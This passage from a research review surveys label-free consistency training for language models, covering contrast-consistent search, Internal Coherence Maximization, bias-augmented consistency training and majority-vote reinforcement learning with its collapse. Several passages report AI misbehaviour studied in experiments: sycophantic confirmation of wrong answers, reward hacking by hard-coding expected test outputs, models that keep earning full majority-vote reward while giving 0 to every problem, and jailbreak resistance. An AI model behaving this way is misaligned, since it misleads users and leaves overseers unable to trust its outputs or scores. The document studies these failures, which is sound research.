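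Contrast-consistent search also can't reduce hallucination by itself, because it doesn't change what the model writes, but it could supply a training signal. Newman and colleagues improved the accuracy of long answers by filtering claims with a probe trained on labels, and a reliable label-free probe could replace it. The objection casts doubt on whether a label-free probe is reliable enough.

### Agreement between an answer and a verdict

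A model can also disagree with its own answers when asked to check them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but said "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2024) measured how often a model's answers match its verdicts on them. For GPT-4, they matched 76% of the time on average over five tasks.

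A model that approved every answer would score 100% on a naive version of this test. Li and colleagues prevent this by introducing a random choice, and their checks don't require knowing the real answer. In arithmetic, a program randomly prompts the model for a right or a wrong answer, then checks whether the model's verdict matches the request. For trivia questions, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, then has to pick out the correct one when the program presents them in random order.

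The program keeps the cases in which the answer and verdict match and fine-tunes the model on both the answers and the verdicts. It then generates new cases with the improved model and repeats the process. The table shows three of the six tasks on which Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B, an openly available model from 2023. In the planning task, the model must change one number in a sum such as 4×19+3×11 to reach a new total. The column for unfiltered training gives the results of training on all of the model's outputs, consistent or not.

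| Task and measure | Before | Unfiltered training | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: answer and verdict match | 79.9% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Trivia: correct answers | 66.3% | 68.4% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| Trivia: correct verdicts | 65.4% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| Arithmetic: answer and verdict match | 62.9% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 96.5% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
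| Arithmetic: correct verdicts | 74.3% | 74.5% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| Planning: answer and verdict match | 71.2% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 97.0% |
| Planning: correct answers | 44.1% | 43.4% | 63.1% | 47.5% |
| Planning: correct verdicts | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, so they are the most relevant to hallucination. Consistency on them rose by 16.5 percentage points, and the model got better at recognising right answers. But the share it answered correctly rose by only 1.2 points, less than after training with no filter.

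Repeating the process can undo its gains. On the planning task, accuracy rose by 19 points in the first round but had lost most of that gain by the third, even as answers and verdicts came to match almost perfectly. A developer who tracked only the consistency score would have missed the decline.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the relative strength of the two roles. If the model judges well but answers badly, or the reverse, the filtered examples mostly reflect the better skill, and only the weaker one improves. If each role catches different mistakes, both can improve. Their check of the training data supports this explanation. In arithmetic, the filter raised the share of correct answers in the training examples from 66% to 83%. On trivia, a score for word overlap with the correct answer rose only from 0.39 to 0.41.

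A likely reason is that checking a sum takes different work from doing it, while checking a birthday from memory uses the same memory as recalling it. If so, verdicts should help more with reasoning problems than with plain facts. The method also seems to need a capable model. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, arithmetic verdicts improved from 54% to 62% correct, but answers fell from 39% to 37%.

### Working out what follows from a statement

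Deductive closure training applies the same idea to everything that follows from a statement. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) call a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible with one another. They call it complete if it also gives high probability to whatever those statements imply. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. They consider this closure necessary for truthfulness, but the six possible orders of the mountains show why it isn't sufficient.

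Training begins with seed texts, and the model writes statements that each seed implies or contradicts, along with questions and answers. From the false seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", it might write that the UK is famous for country music. A program then looks for the most probable set of statements that are consistent with one another, much as in the mountain example, and fine-tunes the model on that set. Pres and colleagues liken this to one round of posterior regularisation, a technique that finds the consistent probabilities closest to the model's own and then trains the model towards them.

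The model may reject the false seed if it is more confident about statements that contradict the seed, such as one about the American South. If it is more confident about the seed, training will spread the error to everything the seed implies.

The seeds can be facts from a trusted source, new information from a user, or text that the model wrote itself. Only the last is label-free. Trusted seeds are labels, but the links between statements let them rule out wrong answers about other statements too. If an outside source confirms that Everest is higher than K2, three of the six possible orders remain. If it also confirms that K2 is higher than Kangchenjunga, only the correct order remains, and the third statement needs no label. Links may therefore be most useful for reducing the number of labels needed rather than eliminating them.

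### Internal Coherence Maximization

The links so far come from logic, which says nothing about most pairs of facts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a looser relation that can connect any two claims. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, marks every claim in a large collection as true or false without outside help, and then trains the model on those pseudo-labels. It looks for the set of labels $D$ that maximises

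$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. For each claim, a program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability the model assigns to this claim's label. The sum of the logs of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is high when all the labels follow one rule that the model can recognise, such as "true claims are marked true". The number $\alpha$ sets the weight on mutual predictability, and $I(D)$ counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule. One such rule for maths problems is that two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct.

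Without the second term, the program could mark every claim "true", which would make each label easy to predict from the rest.

Trying every set of labels is impossible, so the program searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to a few claims, typically eight. It then picks another claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates the score. If the score has gone up, the program keeps the change. If the score has gone down by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. At first, the search can accept a worse set of labels on the way to a better one, but later it rarely does.

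The repair step lets a new claim overturn an old label. Suppose the program has marked "5+5=8" true by chance and then picks the claim "5+5=10". Both can't be true, so it compares the permitted combinations of labels and chooses the one with the higher score. If the other labels already fit correct arithmetic, the program relabels "5+5=8" as false.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on claims from TruthfulQA, using 2,560 for training and 1,000 for testing. Llama 3.1 70B judged the test claims about as accurately after training on its own labels as after training on the correct ones. The 8-billion-parameter version did moderately worse with its own labels. When asked directly, the pretrained models often did no better than chance on these tasks.

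This result is surprising because agreement among repeated answers is a poor guide to truth on TruthfulQA. A model may give a myth as its answer in every sample, yet label the same myth false when the prompt shows other claims labelled true or false. If so, judging claims in relation to each other would draw on information in the model that its ordinary answers don't show.

However, this result is limited evidence about hallucination, because the model only judged claims that other people had written and did not write its own. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on majority answers, it became much better at choosing true answers on the same benchmark but wrote more false ones. The training and test claims also come from one collection, so the model may have learned partly what the false claims in that collection have in common.

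Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They trained it on the language model's own labels for which of two responses was more helpful, harmless and honest. The reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained with this reward model won 60% of comparisons against a version trained with the human-supervised one. But another reward model picked the winners based on general quality, and a winning answer can still contain false claims.

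#### Does mutual predictability answer the objection?

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a reply to the criticism of contrast-consistent search. They say contrast-consistent search only moderately outperformed direct questioning and stayed well below methods that use labels. An arbitrary feature can satisfy its rule about negation, but the model can't predict labels from an arbitrary rule it doesn't recognise, so mutual predictability excludes many wrong answers that the loss in contrast-consistent search permits.

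The method can still settle on wrong answers, because it selects whichever rule the model recognises best. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. When the model was asked which of two poems was better, the method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model's concept of a good poem concerns the sun. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the pretrained model. Truth seems to be salient in TruthfulQA, but there may be nothing to bring out for obscure facts that the model never learned.

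Two checks make the positive result more credible. When Wen and colleagues ran the search on the 8-billion-parameter model starting from entirely wrong labels, accuracy dropped only moderately. They also trained models on labels with the same error rate but randomly placed errors, and the models learned less from those. They suspect that the method's own labels fit the model's understanding better, even where they are wrong. If so, the method's errors are easier to learn from and presumably harder to notice.

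The second admitted limit is that the method doesn't work with long texts such as full biographies, because the model has to read many labelled claims at once. People also have to check that the model interprets an instruction as intended.

In these experiments, removing the logical rules made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. When the task was to compare two responses, removing them nearly always led the program to give every pair the same label. The rules mainly prevented trivial solutions like this one, and most of the useful information came from the model's ability to predict one label from many others.

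### One answer for different framings

Some changes to a prompt, such as adding the word "not", should alter the answer in a particular way, while others shouldn't alter it at all. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's beliefs, as a failure to keep the answer the same when it shouldn't change. A model that can correctly name the capital of Brazil but confirms a user's wrong guess is hallucinating.

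In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first have the model answer a question without any suggestion from the user. They then use a program to add a biasing cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and train the model to give its earlier answer anyway. That answer serves as a pseudo-label, so the method needs no ground-truth labels.

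The tests covered nine kinds of bias. Training on one also reduced biased reasoning on the eight that the model had not seen in training. It also reduced coherent reasoning that leads to the biased answer, which is useful because such reasoning is hard to spot. The method needs a prompt without the bias. A user's opinion is easy to leave out, but multiple-choice options always appear in some order, so the method can't directly remove a preference for the first option.

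Activation consistency training applies the same idea inside the model. It trains the activations for the biased prompt to match those for the neutral prompt by penalising the squared distance between them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on outputs in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, but training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers say they had wrongly expected training on activations to be more effective.

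Both versions train the model to repeat its neutral answer and ignore any suggestion, even one that contains good information, so the model can only be as accurate as its neutral answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on neutral prompts, 50% when the user suggests a wrong answer and 95% when the user suggests a right one. Perfect copying would make all three figures 80%. That would reduce false statements if more than a third of the suggestions are wrong, and increase them if fewer are.

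Unlike a majority vote, this kind of training favors the answer to the neutral prompt, because a developer has decided that prompt is more trustworthy. That decision adds outside knowledge about where the model tends to be right, even though it doesn't label the answer to any particular question. This knowledge probably explains why the method can correct answers that a vote among biased samples would reinforce.

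### Consistency training on models with planted faults

That decision is less safe if the model's neutral answers are also faulty. Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested consistency training on 108 models in which they had planted a fault, using seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned a model until it showed the fault, had it produce pseudo-labels with a consistency method, and then trained it on them. They compared how often the fault appeared before and after the final step.

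There were four kinds of fault:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- Emergent misalignment means harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one. Here, the models had learned to give risky financial advice.
- In the spurious-correlation experiments, models learned to rate restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned "ambiance".
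- For sycophancy, models saw about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then often confirmed wrong answers as well.

Five of the seven methods produced pseudo-labels. The first took the most probable of three answers, the second used a ranking model to choose among answers from three decoding methods, and the third kept answers that stayed the same in another format. The fourth had the model revise its own draft, and the fifth had it score its own answer. The other two methods were bias-augmented training and activation consistency training.

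The table's second column gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training. The third gives the share of runs, across all seven methods, in which the fault became rarer. The remaining columns give the average change in percentage points, so a negative number means fewer faults. The average changes come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but the third column also includes ten runs per fault on models with 70 billion.

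| Planted fault | Rate before | Runs with fewer faults | Five pseudo-label methods | Bias-augmented | Activation | Retraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

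Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but usually increased sycophancy. The effects varied a lot between runs. For example, choosing among decoding methods cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average but increased it in about a fifth of runs. Africa and Mani therefore rely more on the direction of the change than on its size.

#### The effect of retraining

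The last column comes from a control experiment in which the model wrote one greedy answer to each prompt, without random sampling, and then trained on these answers without comparing or filtering them. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as most of the consistency methods. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, and little from selecting them by agreement.

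A second experiment also suggests that choosing the most consistent answer was not what reduced reward hacking. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidate answers per prompt from one to 16. If the choice had caused the reduction, more candidates should have helped. When the model scored its own answers, reward hacking fell by 22% with one candidate and 7% with 16. When answers were chosen by probability, it fell by 17% with one candidate and 10% with 16.

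Retraining alone doesn't explain all the effects. In matched comparisons, choosing among decoding methods reduced reward hacking by 29 points more than the control did. Sycophancy rose under most of the methods but stayed nearly level in the control. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy. The evidence is weak because only one method differed significantly from the control in the matched runs, and most of the methods also sampled at random while the control did not.

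The effect was similar when a separate reward model chose the answers, with sycophancy falling in only two of 20 runs. The risk is therefore not limited to models that judge themselves, since any selection method that favors agreeable answers can reinforce them.

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of training on agreement depends on how stable a fault is. Their sycophantic models nearly always followed one template of praise and confirmation, whereas the reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. Training on agreement would therefore strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. In support, they report that the outputs of two models of different sizes differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence of stability, because it compares two models rather than repeated answers from one. Still, the explanation fits the earlier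 findings on self-consistent errors, which agreement also fails to expose.

#### Size, earlier training and lost ability

The results were quite different at 70 billion parameters, where the pseudo-label methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by an average of 22. Africa and Mani suspect that reward hacking is more coherent in larger models, which would make it more stable. They ran each combination only once at this size, so the reversal needs to be replicated, but it is still a good reason not to assume that results from small models will carry over to large ones.

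The increase in sycophancy also depends on the model's earlier training. The pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the pretrained-only version of Llama-3.1-8B, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned version. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the danger may be smaller in practice than the overall average suggests.

The largest improvements in the table are also suspect. In the paper's breakdown by method, models scored only 26–28% on the multiple-choice test MMLU after the bias-augmented and activation methods, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 52–53% after the other methods. Other averages in the paper are lower and hard to reconcile with these. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop cheating because it is no longer able to. Agreeing with a user takes much less skill, which might be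 why sycophancy persisted.

That would also help to explain a conflict with Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani instead attribute the conflict to the starting models, because the ordinary models Irpan and colleagues used are rarely sycophantic when answering neutral prompts, whereas the models with planted faults often showed the fault in those answers too. But their example of a neutral prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to confirm. It isn't obvious how the explanation would work for that prompt, though it may be right for some others.

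### From planted faults to ordinary errors

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what is wrong and can measure it directly, without first finding out which of the model's beliefs are false. The experiments show that the same method of consistency training can make one known fault more common and another less common. They also show why a comparison with plain retraining is necessary. Without it, researchers could credit agreement for an improvement that any fine-tuning on the model's own outputs would have produced.

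Sycophancy comes closest to hallucination, because a model that confirms a wrong sum makes a false statement about something it could have worked out. But sycophancy is one habit that affects answers to many questions, so strengthening it on some questions strengthens it on others. Most factual errors are separate mistakes. Training on a model's wrong belief about a capital, for example, need not affect its wrong belief about a birthday.

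The faults also came from brief fine-tuning, on about 20 examples in the case of sycophancy, so later fine-tuning might easily overwrite them. A popular myth that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data is probably harder to overwrite. The large reductions in reward hacking therefore give little reason to expect the same training to remove such a myth, and we can't infer from the increase in sycophancy how much the training would strengthen one.

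A closer test would plant individual false facts in a model so that it gave some of them in every sample and others in only a third. Researchers could then apply consistency training and count how many of each kind became more or less common, with plain retraining as the control.

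## Reinforcement learning from majority votes on reasoning problems

The longest label-free training runs use maths problems, because a program can easily check whether two final answers match. The errors in these runs are usually mistakes in reasoning rather than failures to recall a fact, so the runs are only indirect evidence about hallucination. But a wrong answer is still a false statement, and the runs show what happens when a model trains on agreement for hundreds of rounds.

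### The training loop

Earlier methods usually trained on majority answers only once or a few times. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers in 2022. In 2024, Prasad and colleagues proposed self-consistency preference optimisation, which turns the votes into preference pairs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods can improve a model, and extends the idea to a continuing loop of reinforcement learning.

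In each round of training, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program reads the final answer from each solution, ignores solutions that don't have one, and finds the most frequent answer to each problem. Solutions that end in that answer receive the majority-vote reward, and an update makes them more probable. The updated model writes the solutions for the next round, so the votes change as the model does. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, that problem stops changing the model, because the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each reward, which leaves zero.

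### Early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of loop in *TTRL* for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. They took each majority vote over 64 solutions and trained on 32 of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

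| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
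| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All six models improved on all three maths tests, often by a lot. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% means about 12 correct answers instead of four. The changes on GPQA Diamond's science questions were much smaller, ranging from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.9.

In the capitals example, training could at best make one sample as accurate as a vote of the original model, but these models did better. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out that a vote among 64 solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, while a single solution from the trained model was right on 83.4%. Training on one test also improved this model's results on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

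Part of the gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. A model that has only been pretrained may solve a problem but fail to mark its final answer as the scoring program expects. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes much of the early improvement to learning the right format. The results of Zuo and colleagues fit this explanation. On MATH-500, four models without post-training gained 20–40 points, while eight models with post-training gained 1–18, although some of those had less room to improve. Qwen models can also improve when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so a large gain on Qwen doesn't prove that the votes supplied useful information.

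Shafayat and colleagues used a stricter test, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems and evaluating it on others. After training on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 old AIME problems, the model's peak accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC was about double the original model's and essentially matched the peak from training on correct answers. After training on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, peak accuracy was again roughly double the original model's, but only about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers.

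They also tried test-time training. A vote among the trained model's answers was noticeably better than a vote among the original model's, but the improvement was fairly small. This result is closer to the capitals example, where training didn't improve the vote at all.

### Rewards for low entropy and high confidence

A majority vote gives an answer that loses narrowly the same reward as one that appears only once. EMPO, a 2025 method by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, grades the reward instead. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, and each answer's reward is the share of samples in its group. If five of eight answers mean one thing, two mean another and one differs from both, the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, compared with 1, 0 and 0 under a majority vote.

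The average reward in this example is $0.625^2+0.25^2+0.125^2$, or about 0.47. This average is the same quantity as the expected confidence that Tian and colleagues used to rank biographies. It reaches its maximum of 1, and semantic entropy is zero, when all the answers have the same meaning. EMPO could therefore work on short factual answers with varied wording, but like majority voting, it gives full reward to self-consistent errors.

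Other methods score a solution without comparing it to any others. Agarwal and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues, both in 2025, rewarded models for having low entropy at each step of writing. For a solution of $T$ tokens (the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time), the reward is

$$r=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token at step $t$. The reward is highest when the model is sure of every token. Agarwal and colleagues also used the average log-probability of the tokens actually written. He and colleagues describe the early gains from this line of work as encouraging, but list Agarwal and colleagues among those who also found serious failures.

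### From improvement to collapse

When Shafayat and colleagues continued training on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at about the same time, so the reward no longer measured progress. This stage is called collapse. Training on correct answers instead kept improving the model slowly over the same period. Collapse also occurred on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the set.

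The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. On one question, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. On another, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned the full reward, because its other solutions to each question also ended in 0.

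Collapse has occurred in more than one research group's setup. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority answers fell sharply in three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during majority-vote training on MATH.

He et al. tested whether better training settings could prevent the fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO dataset and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the randomness of sampling, the size of the update batches, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Some settings delayed the fall considerably, but accuracy eventually fell with nearly all of them. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training failed at about 1,000 steps,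 or roughly four passes through the training set.

The timing also depends on the model. The pretrained-only version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Llama with further training lasted longer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, more than 80% of the rewards were accurate throughout the run. He and colleagues conclude that training with rewards based on a model's own outputs inevitably collapses. The DeepSeek run may have been too short to show a collapse, but their evidence is still stronger for some models than for others.

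#### Different rewards, different failures

He et al. also compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With all five, accuracy rose and then fell, but the models' outputs went wrong in different ways.

Majority voting and self-certainty (the reward Intuitor uses) took the longest to fail, and neither caused a collapse within one pass through the training set. A vote compares only final answers, so the model can't raise its reward just by using more predictable words in its reasoning.

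Rewarding the total probability of a solution made the solutions too short. Total probability is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a solution of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.37, but one of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. Leaving out reasoning can therefore raise the reward much more than improving the reasoning can.

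The two entropy rewards had the opposite effect. They average over tokens, so adding easily predicted text, such as a repeated phrase, raises the score. The models filled their solutions with repetition, which increased the reward by lowering their entropy but didn't make them better at mathematics.

### What happens to a single problem

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They rewarded average log-probability instead of agreement with a vote, and trained for 100 rounds with eight solutions per round. They then checked whether training had changed the correctness of the model's greedy answer.

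Training changed the model's answer on only three of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer. This is close to what the sharpening theorem predicts, although the theorem allows no changes at all if the favoured answer stays the same.

The two corrections are also less surprising because the training signal already favoured the right answer. On both problems, the highest-reward solution was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. He and colleagues later trained the model on each of six other problems, for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and its answers to the same two problems still became correct. This shows that an update can help with problems outside the training set, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because there were only two test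 problems and the model was already close to the right answer on both.

#### When correct answers disappear

Results for single problems can look quite different when a model trains on a whole test. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each problem through majority-vote training. It calls a problem "learned" if the model goes from failing it to solving it, and "degraded" if the model could solve it at first but became less accurate on it. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

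| Model | Accuracy before → after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy rose for all three models, but almost none of the improvement came from problems they had been unable to solve. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 points while it learned to solve only 0.4% of the problems, so nearly all of its gain must have come from answering correctly more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

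If all of Llama's degraded problems had ended with no correct samples, its final accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, but it was 52.1%. So some of these problems must have kept part of their accuracy, unless the two figures come from different points in training. "Learned" also seems to be a much stricter category than "degraded", so the ratio between them exaggerates the harm. The result still shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls.

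The losses happened early in training. Lin and colleagues looked at the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately. On these problems, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of training steps at the start, but almost never by the last third of training. The winning answer often changed from one step to the next before settling. They call this early period the correct-answer extinction window, because a correct answer can still win a vote during it but rarely recovers afterwards.

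Correct answers became rarer after losing votes, as Brasília did in the capitals example, but unlike Brasília they had often won at first. Sampling noise could have changed the outcome of some close votes, or training on other problems could have shifted the model's answers. The window was shorter on harder tests and much less noticeable in the stronger models, which had fewer close votes to lose.

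### How shared parameters can cause collapse

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain why a model ends up answering 0 to everything, because different problems would still have different answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers lack a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable. Two papers from October 2026 offer partial explanations, both starting from the fact that the model uses the same parameters for every problem.

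Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a simplified model to explain the collapse. (This is not the Ding who measured agreement in GPT-4.1.) There are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The number $z_i$ is the log of the odds that the model answers + to problem $i$:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could stand for anything that moves all the answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a certain number.

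Suppose each vote uses three samples and the model answers + with probability $p$. The average push that the vote gives towards + is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when the model leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −. With a step size of $\eta$, the average change in $z_i$ over time is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\overline F$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term sharpens the answer to one problem. It gets smaller as $N$ grows, because training returns to each problem less often. The second term doesn't shrink in this way, because every problem contributes to changing $v$.

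If half the problems lean towards + and half lean equally strongly towards −, the pushes cancel and $\overline F$ is zero. But this balance may be unstable. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.62 on every problem, and random variation in the samples then moves all the problems slightly towards +. The model now gives its preferred answer with probability 0.64 on the problems that lean towards + and 0.60 on the others. The first group pushes towards + with a strength of 0.065, while the second pushes towards − with a strength of only 0.048. The difference moves $v$ further towards +, which makes the imbalance worse.

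When the model is more confident, the difference between the pushes restores the balance. If the probabilities start at 0.90 and the same kind of disturbance changes them to 0.91 and 0.89, the pushes are 0.067 towards + and 0.076 towards −. The boundary between the two cases is a probability of about 0.79.

The outcome depends on which happens first. If each problem becomes confident quickly, the shared drift stops growing. If there are many problems, each one takes longer to become confident, so the drift has more time to change the answers to all of them. In simulations, collapse became likely when the number of problems exceeded roughly

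$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F_0\big)}$$

where $F_0$ is the initial push on a problem towards its preferred answer and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. With $\lambda=0.1$ and initial probabilities of 0.62, the limit is about 500 problems. Below it, accuracy in the simulations stayed near its starting level of 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50% as every problem ended up with the same answer, while the majority-vote reward approached 1. This would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more training problems but not with 128 or fewer.

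Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Majority-vote training often made it collapse, giving the same answer to every input. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, but adding such a direction back made it collapse. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

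The exact predictions were less successful. Ding used measurements of the initial network to predict which settings would lead to collapse, and was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models. In the simplified model, the network initially favours the answer that takes over on half of the problems, whereas a language model would initially favour 0 on few maths problems. A shared preference for 0 would therefore have to grow from a much weaker start.

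### How wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* addresses the early stage of training, when majority votes work nearly as well as correct answers even though many are wrong. Each update to the model adds together the gradients, or directions of parameter change, from all the problems in a batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and matters mainly if its gradient points in the same direction as those of many other wrong votes.

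The argument depends on how directions add up. Suppose $B$ of them have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$, which is zero if they have nothing in common and one if they are identical. The length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradients from correct answers had an average alignment of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. The differences between the gradients from wrong votes and those from correct answers had an alignment below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards.

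Even an alignment of 0.022 matters in a large batch. If the errors are completely unaligned and every vector has length 1, the sum of 16 useful gradients has length 4.6 and the sum of 16 errors has length 4.0. With 256 of each, the lengths are 41 and 16. The useful sum grows faster because the gradients' shared direction accumulates, while the errors mostly cancel out.

Measurements on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters support this. The researchers estimated the cosine between the average update from votes and the average update from correct answers, where 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. The cosine was 1, within the margin of error, for every model.

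They also changed some rewards to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Randomly reversing about 20% of the rewards based on correct answers left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share according to solution length reduced it to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the useful direction. Intuitor, which rewards confident wording on every problem, had a cosine of 0.90. A reward can therefore contain many mistakes and still guide training well, as long as the mistakes don't follow a common rule.

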